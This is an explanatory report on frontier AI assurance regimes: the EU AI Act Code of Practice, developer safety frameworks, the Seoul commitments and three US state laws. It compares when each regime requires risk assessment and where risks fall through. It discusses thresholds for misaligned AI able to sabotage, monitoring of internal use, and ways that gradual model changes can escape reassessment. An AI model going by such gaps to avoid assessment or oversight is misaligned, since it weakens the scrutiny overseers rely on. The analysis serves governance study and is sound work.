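# Gaps between overlapping frontier AI assurance regimes and what falls through them

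## What are the frontier AI assurance regimes, and who stands behind each?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and outsiders see little of how they do it. Since 2023, these companies and several governments have drawn up rules and promises meant to give outsiders reason to believe that someone assesses and manages a model's risks. Each such set of rules or promises is an assurance regime.

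Assurance differs from safety because it requires evidence that outsiders can check, so a developer can handle a model with great care and still offer no assurance. It also matters who receives the evidence. California law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send a detailed report to the regulator, and the public may get a summary or nothing.

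The regimes overlap a good deal, but they have different triggers, assess different objects and list different harms. These differences can leave a coverage gap, where a risk falls within the general aim of every regime but none clearly requires anyone to assess, reduce or report it. Finding a gap takes some knowledge of who wrote each regime, whom it binds, who enforces it and what consequences a breach has.

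### Models, systems and the path to a product

A model is a trained neural network. Training produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions through which people use it. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. A model's affordances are the things it can act on in a given setting, such as the internet or a company's data. The same model can power a chat window that only returns text and a coding agent that can change files on a firm's servers. Most of the duties described below apply to the model, though much of the harm a model can do depends on the system.

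The developer of a frontier model tests it for dangerous capabilities during training. The developer's staff may start using the model for work such as writing code or running experiments before any customer does. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released beyond it. Outside testers may also get access before release. The company can then sell access through an app or a programming interface, restrict access to chosen customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

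After a model is released, other people change it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Both produce a derivative, and a person or company that changes a model someone else developed is a downstream modifier. Other firms then build models and derivatives into products, often with scaffolds the original developer has never seen.

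### What the developers have promised

The earliest regime was a set of promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to President Biden's White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. Eight more companies joined that September. No body enforced the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

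Safety frameworks came next. These are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first policy appeared in September of that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

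The typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and ties security measures and release limits to them. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether it has kept to it and can rewrite it.

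The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned this practice into a joint pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable. Four more companies have joined since. Nineteen months after the summit, twelve frameworks had been published, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not met the central commitment to publish one.

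A company that does poorly here risks only its reputation, and outside groups have tried to grade how well companies do. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, collects several of these grades. One tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. The organisation SaferAI rated the risk management of companies with published frameworks, and the best scored 34 percent. These grades depend on each grader's own criteria.

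CSIS treats Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a test of the voluntary approach. Mythos could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. This restriction was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but "no authority could have compelled that decision", and another company might have released the model.

### Government testing institutes

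The British and American governments each set up an institute to test frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is now the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS sees the new names as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety after 2024.

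Neither institute is a regulator. They test models that developers voluntarily give them access to, and a developer that declines faces no fine from either. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and after the Mythos release it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House considered going further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would be released to the public only after they were proven safe. The executive order that followed in June 2026 created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release.

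In the same month, the US government also used a stronger tool that sits outside any assurance regime. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model. Such an order can stop access to a model overnight, but outsiders learn nothing from it about what anyone tested or found.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

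The EU AI Act is a regulation that the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk that depend on what people use a system for, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. A separate part covers general-purpose models, whatever their use, and applies to any provider that places one on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

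Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's strictest tier, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act leaves these duties vague, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

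Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) describes the incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, while a company outside the Code has to prove compliance some other way. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support in the month the Code was published. Meta announced that it would not sign.

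The Code's safety chapter requires more than most companies were doing in 2025. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must write down in advance what level of risk it would accept, and release a model only if every systemic risk is within that level. But the signatory chooses the level. CSET also faults the chapter for its secrecy, since providers publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as is necessary to manage the risk.

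The Act's model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

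The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Enforcement of the rules for AI systems is well behind. National authorities do much of this work, and Gao notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their point of contact, which was due by August 2025. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The EU can therefore already inspect a frontier model before its rules for many high-risk products built on that model take effect.

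### The three state laws

No US federal statute sets comparable duties for frontier developers, but three states have passed their own. The first was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written SB 1047, a much stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. It also says that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures.

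New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly cut back after it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The amendments brought the act into line with California's. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

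Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. It copies most of the California text and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer.

All three laws centre on the "large frontier developer", a company above set levels of training computation and revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it, report on new models when it releases them, and summarise for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in their dates, enforcers and sanctions.

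| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Brings penalty cases | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
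| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |

Secondary accounts conflict on when SB 53 takes effect. CSIS gives January 2027, while Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), which reproduces the penalty clause with its legislative history, gives 1 January 2026. The confusion may come from the statute, since the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets January 2027 as the date for the first annual reports by state agencies. For New York, the amending bill in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) changes the start date from ninety days after signature to 1 January 2027.

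The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, delays its framework and audit clauses until 2028. The clauses on incident reports and on reports for new models have no later date of their own, so on a plain reading they apply from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise gives 2027 as the start for the whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure statement with the state. CSIS also misstates the normal Illinois deadline for incident reports, giving 15 days where the enacted text has 72 hours.

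California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. New York's amending bill has the same gap, as does the version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and hides an incident breaks the law in all three states but faces no civil penalty under these clauses.

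California's penalties are small by European standards, even for large companies. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion risks up to $300 million under the EU Act and $1 million per violation in California. The size of the penalties is probably less important than the fact that California's Attorney General can now take a large developer to court for departing from its own safety framework, which was only a voluntary commitment in 2024.

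### A common origin

The regimes resemble one another because they developed together. CSIS calls this process coevolution and distinguishes it from the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad through the pull of the EU market. In its account, the first influential document was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used a threshold of training computation to identify the most powerful models. Most of the state bills still use that threshold. EU negotiators, who were working on their own chapter at about the same time, also used it as a benchmark. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then its threshold was already in use elsewhere.

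People moved between the projects too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, soon after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing the EU working group on technical risk mitigation for the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. Both also co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same few companies and many of the same civil society groups commented on drafts in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany.

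Overlapping membership shows that ideas could have passed from one text to the next, but not which ones did. For the state laws, the wording is better evidence. All three list the same ten topics that a safety framework must cover, in the same order and nearly the same words. New York's version requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Both legislatures also stated in their findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The core duty in these statutes is thus to do what the leading companies were already doing, now with a penalty for failing to do it. For the EU, the case for influence rests more on timing and personnel, and the Code's longer list of harms suggests that European drafters decided its scope independently.

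Because these regimes share an origin, they are more likely to repeat one another's omissions than independent checks would be, so having several of them is less reassuring. This is an inference from their history and needs testing against the clauses. Some omissions are already visible. None of the later state laws includes the shutdown requirement of SB 1047, and the legislature removed a provision from an early version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying models with unacceptable risks. As a result, no official in California, New York or Illinois can use these laws to stop a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous.

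### The position in December 2026

Two of the binding regimes, the EU Act and California's SB 53, are in force at the start of December 2026. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will deploy the same models in those states as everywhere else.

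That standard may not last. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override them. A bipartisan discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, followed on 4 June. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, though CSIS finds that the draft's chapter on frontier models has the same main requirements as the state laws it would displace.

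## What sets off an obligation under each regime?

Each regime ties its duties to particular events, so a risk that arises between those events can go unassessed even when every company complies. Where this can happen depends on what triggers the duty, what the developer must assess, who owes the duty, and when a new assessment is due. All the regimes attach some duty to the release of a new model, but their requirements differ much more for the months before release and for later changes.

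| Regime | Trigger | Thing assessed | Who owes the duty | Fresh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Points the developer chooses during development, then release in the EU | The model, including its main versions | Signatories that provide a systemic-risk model | When the case for safety weakens materially, and every six months for top models |
| Anthropic's framework | The calendar, and release or internal use of a much riskier model | All released models together, plus some internal ones | Anthropic | Every three to six months |
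| OpenAI's framework | A model reaching a set level of capability | Models and agent systems | OpenAI | After significant changes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | First outside release, or a set level of capability | The model | Google DeepMind | For later versions with material gains |
| Seoul commitments | Development and release | Models or systems | Signatory companies | No date |
| State laws | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The model | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | After a substantial modification |

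### The Code of Practice

The Code has the most detailed timetable. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Most of the timing rules are in Commitments 1, 4 and 7.

Commitment 1 requires a safety framework, and the deadline for it can start to run before training ends. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the computation threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before it releases the model in the EU. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

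The framework covers how a signatory company manages risk across its models. It must include the points at which the company will run extra tests, the criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards the company will add as risk rises, and an estimate of when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. The company reviews the framework every twelve months after release, or earlier if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it.

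Measure 1.2 creates two grades of testing. The signatory runs the lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards of rigour. The signatory chooses when to run them and has to justify the choice. The timing could depend on dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development, or when the model gets new users or new affordances.

The full process has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and, if not, add safeguards and start again. A signatory must complete it before release and repeat it whenever the Model Report, described below, needs an update.

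The signatory decides whether risk is acceptable using risk tiers that it defines itself under Measure 4.1. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory also has to leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and safeguards may fail. For cyber offence, a company might put a model that finds flaws in small programs in a lower tier, and a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided in a higher one. The Code does not fix where the higher tier begins, so two companies with identical test results could owe different safeguards.

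Measure 4.2 makes an acceptable result a condition for developing and using a model as well as for releasing it.

Under Commitment 7, release triggers the most paperwork. The signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and an outline of the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office should have the report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send a partial version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The signatory must finish its assessment before release, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

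After release, Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include:

- a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems;
- a serious incident or near miss;
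- better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results.

If the company itself makes the change and plans to release it, the new assessment and report must come first.

A signatory also owes an update at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. A model that its developer adjusts every few weeks has nearly always changed, so under the Code's text the first exception should rarely apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary, gives that exception as "no material change", which would excuse far more updates. The Code's text takes precedence, but the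 difference shows how easily a regular duty can become one that depends on the company's judgement.

These obligations apply to the model, which the Code defines broadly. In the European Commission's glossary, one model can have many versions, and an assessment has to include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The Code covers systems indirectly, by requiring the signatory to test the model before release with tools and scaffolds like those it expects users to have, including any in products it is planning. A product nobody anticipated at release gets an assessment only if it later meets the conditions for an update.

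### The companies' capability thresholds

Anthropic's framework used to tie safeguards to capability thresholds throughout, as most company frameworks do, but since February 2026 much of it has followed a schedule instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, July) sets four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responds by keeping filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass them, and security for the model's weights. A model crosses the next threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic would then extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on how to detect such threats.

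The other two thresholds concern what models do inside organisations. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The company plans to describe its monitoring and the remaining risk in public reports.

Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI capabilities to improve, or for Anthropic to expect them to improve, at twice the normal rate (two years of progress in one), with automation as a plausible main cause. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training resources each year, the threshold is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. After crossing the threshold, Anthropic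 plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically and obtain an outside review of its reports.

These are the company's own plans. The policy also contains stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic recommends but "cannot commit to following" alone. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It now argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people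 had relied on.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such significantly greater risks. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

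OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends more directly on capability levels, which it tracks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, although harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess.

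A High rating triggers different requirements in different areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds that High capability in weapons or cybersecurity requires security controls and, for outside release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, large-scale internal use probably also requires safeguards against misalignment. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls. The commentary adds that the framework had not yet specified responses to Critical capability.

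For OpenAI's Astra model, the trigger was a test result obtained before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that, based on a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model to receive it. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

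By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues for a much earlier trigger, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

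The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets critical capability levels, with alert thresholds below them so that tests can show when a model is approaching one. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews the argument for the model's safety before release. For levels that concern AI research, it also reviews this argument before large-scale internal use.

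### Seoul and the state laws

The Seoul commitments cover a longer stretch of a model's life than the other regimes. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their "models or systems" before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The word "systems" brings in agents and products, which the state laws largely leave out. But the commitments set no dates and don't define which changes require a new assessment. Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance* that the commitments lack specific guidance on implementation.

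The state laws have a narrower and firmer trigger. Under California's SB 53, which the other two states largely copied, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation of the model.

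Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define a substantial modification, so the developer can choose a lenient rule, though it must then follow it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Neither deadline requires anyone to retest a model.

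The same test result can also count differently under a company's policy and under the law. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as SB 53 defines it, and addresses the law's requirements in separate documents.

### One model over seven months

The table below follows a hypothetical model through 2028, when all three state laws will apply in full if they survive. The model is clearly more capable than its developer's earlier ones. The developer has signed the Code and the Seoul commitments and is large enough for the state laws to cover it. Each company's row assumes that the developer has adopted that company's framework. The table marks a duty as clear if the text requires action when the event occurs, whatever the developer concludes about the model, unclear if the duty depends on a doubtful reading of the text or on the developer's own finding, and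 absent if the text requires no action.

| | January: training ends | February: staff use the model | March: tests with safeguards off | May: release | June: a customer fine-tunes it | July: it runs an agent product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Clear | Unclear | Clear | Clear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Unclear | Unclear |
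| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Absent | Clear | Absent | Unclear |
| Seoul commitments | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Unclear | Unclear |
| State laws | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Clear | Unclear | Absent |

In January, only the Code sets a definite requirement. The developer must already be running light tests at the points it has chosen. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this stage only if the developer finds Critical capability. The Seoul pledge to assess risks during training applies "as appropriate".

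It is harder to tell which obligations internal use in February sets off, even under the Code. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of use includes the signatory's own. But Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment only before release, so a developer could argue that light tests are enough for internal work. There is also a wider legal dispute over whether the AI Act applies to in-house models at all. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts only once the company has decided that the model poses significantly greater risks. In California, the developer sends the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much it reports depends on how much its framework requires it to assess.

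The March tests are part of good practice because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. The Code requires evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. It also requires sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers, or an equally effective alternative. Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work might cover the tests, but the policy does not mention them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing as the company's safeguard during research, though this account of its practice is separate from the 2025 framework. Under SB 53, the developer can give outside testers the unguarded model without having to publish a transparency report. If a test causes harm, duties to report incidents may apply, but only after the event.

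May is the only month in which every regime imposes a clear duty. Even then, the Code requires a complete assessment, while the report under the state laws can summarise whatever assessments the developer's framework called for.

In June a customer, rather than the original developer, changes the model. The Code may require the developer to update its report if the customer's work materially changes the model's capabilities, but the developer may not know what the customer has done. A separate EU test for modified models determines whether the customer takes on duties of its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats opening a model to fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new review, which is different from reviewing each customer's version. The state laws could apply if the developer hosts the altered model and the alteration is substantial under the developer's own rule.

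The July product uses the same weights as the model released in May, with new tools and perhaps the ability to work for hours without supervision. On a plain reading, the state laws require no new report because the model has not changed. The Code requires an update before the launch if these additions are a material change. If the developer planned the product before May and tested the model for it, the developer may have no further obligation. Otherwise, the next fixed check under the Code comes in November, six months after release.

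### How small changes add up

The months after release are harder to cover than a table of single events suggests, because developers rarely make just one change. When changes accumulate, the choice of baseline matters as much as the definition of "material". Suppose a developer updates a model every month, each update raises its score on a dangerous capability by 4 percent, and the developer treats a 10 percent rise as material. No update is material compared with the version before it, but after six updates the score has risen by about 27 percent (1.04⁶ ≈ 1.27). If the developer had compared each version with the last one it fully assessed, the rise would have passed 10 percent at the third update (1.04³ ≈ 1.12).

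Measurement error makes the problem worse. If a test is accurate only to within 5 percent, a developer cannot reliably detect a gain of 4 percent, and it can honestly report after each update that it found no difference. Separate updates that add memory, add internet access and let the model work for longer might also each look harmless when tested individually, even though together they allow the model to carry out a long attack.

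Reviews on fixed dates detect accumulated change, but with a delay. In the example, a six-monthly review would find the 27 percent rise about three months after the model had passed the developer's own limit. More frequent reviews shorten the delay but leave less time for each test. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had completed one round three days late and said that the extra days had produced better tests. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

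The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a trigger meant to address this problem. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both triggers applied whether or not any individual change was important.

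Anthropic's current timing rules do not include the 2024 trigger. The Risk Reports partly replace it, since they cover all released models at least every six months. But Anthropic sets no maximum age for the tests behind a report, and it can analyse similar models as a group. It must publish a separate analysis of any model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card, the document that companies publish with a new model, counts as such an analysis, so the baseline for comparison can rise with each release.

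The Code handles cumulative changes better. Measure 7.6 refers to the case for safety in the existing Model Report, so a developer that reads it fairly will add up all the changes since that report. The Code's weakness is the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To use the exemption, a signatory compares a new model with a safe reference model and can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A reference model must either predate the Code or have completed the full assessment process, with a report to the AI Office.

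The Code is unclear about whether a model that went through a reduced version of that process under the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If so, a company could raise the baseline in small steps. Otherwise, every comparison goes back to a model that had a full assessment, which limits the drift. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better, and the AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance.

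In each of these regimes, the developer first decides what is material, and deciding that a change is material means more work for the developer and possibly a delay. Developers do not always decide in their own favour. OpenAI, for example, published its finding on Astra within a day of reaching it, though this meant stricter safeguards. The Code also limits a signatory's discretion by making it state in advance what would invalidate its case for safety, which the AI Office can then check against later events.

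Even a developer acting in good faith can find it difficult to decide whether a threshold has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier version of its threshold for AI research and wrote that ruling the threshold out required more subjective assessments than it would like. By November, the answer also depended on whether the threshold was applied to one model or to the whole company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

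Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A series of models can each pass a test while the company's research as a whole crosses the line, and assessing one model at a time would miss this. The timing is also open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

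## Where does each regime rely on another?

A frontier developer may be subject to four or five regimes at once, but the same work often serves several of them. One regime may accept a report or assessment that the developer made for another. Several may draw on the same document, usually the developer's own safety framework. A regime may also have no rule on a matter because its drafters or commentators expect a different regime to cover it. The texts usually specify when a regime accepts outside work, but expectations about other regimes are harder to document and must often be inferred.

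### Reports and assessments that count twice

California's incident reporting rules allow the state to defer to federal standards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. If a developer makes this declaration and then breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

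New York has nearly the same clause, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a developer using the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time. California's clause has no such requirement, so the state could approve a federal channel and stop receiving incident reports directly. Its yearly public summary would then shrink, because it covers only incidents that the state office has reviewed. This loss of information is inferred from the deference stated in the text.

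Illinois also has a deference clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The law firm noted in September that Congress had not yet enacted a comprehensive AI framework, so the three clauses have little to defer to, although federal guidance could qualify without an act of Congress. Governor JB Pritzker complained about Congress's inaction when he signed the Illinois bill, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

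Outside incident reporting, California and New York mostly do not accept compliance with another regime in place of their own requirements. The duties in both states' acts apply in addition to those under other laws, so a Model Report for the EU's AI Office does not replace a transparency report in California. The developer can reuse the text, since SB 53 accepts the required information inside a larger document such as a system card. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, even if the contract requires no safety check.

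*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) offers a route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, but states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office can therefore check more than a signatory's paperwork.

The Code's lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models operates within a single regime, but here too one assessment stands in for another. Appendix 2, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets three conditions for each risk:

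- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model;
- the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

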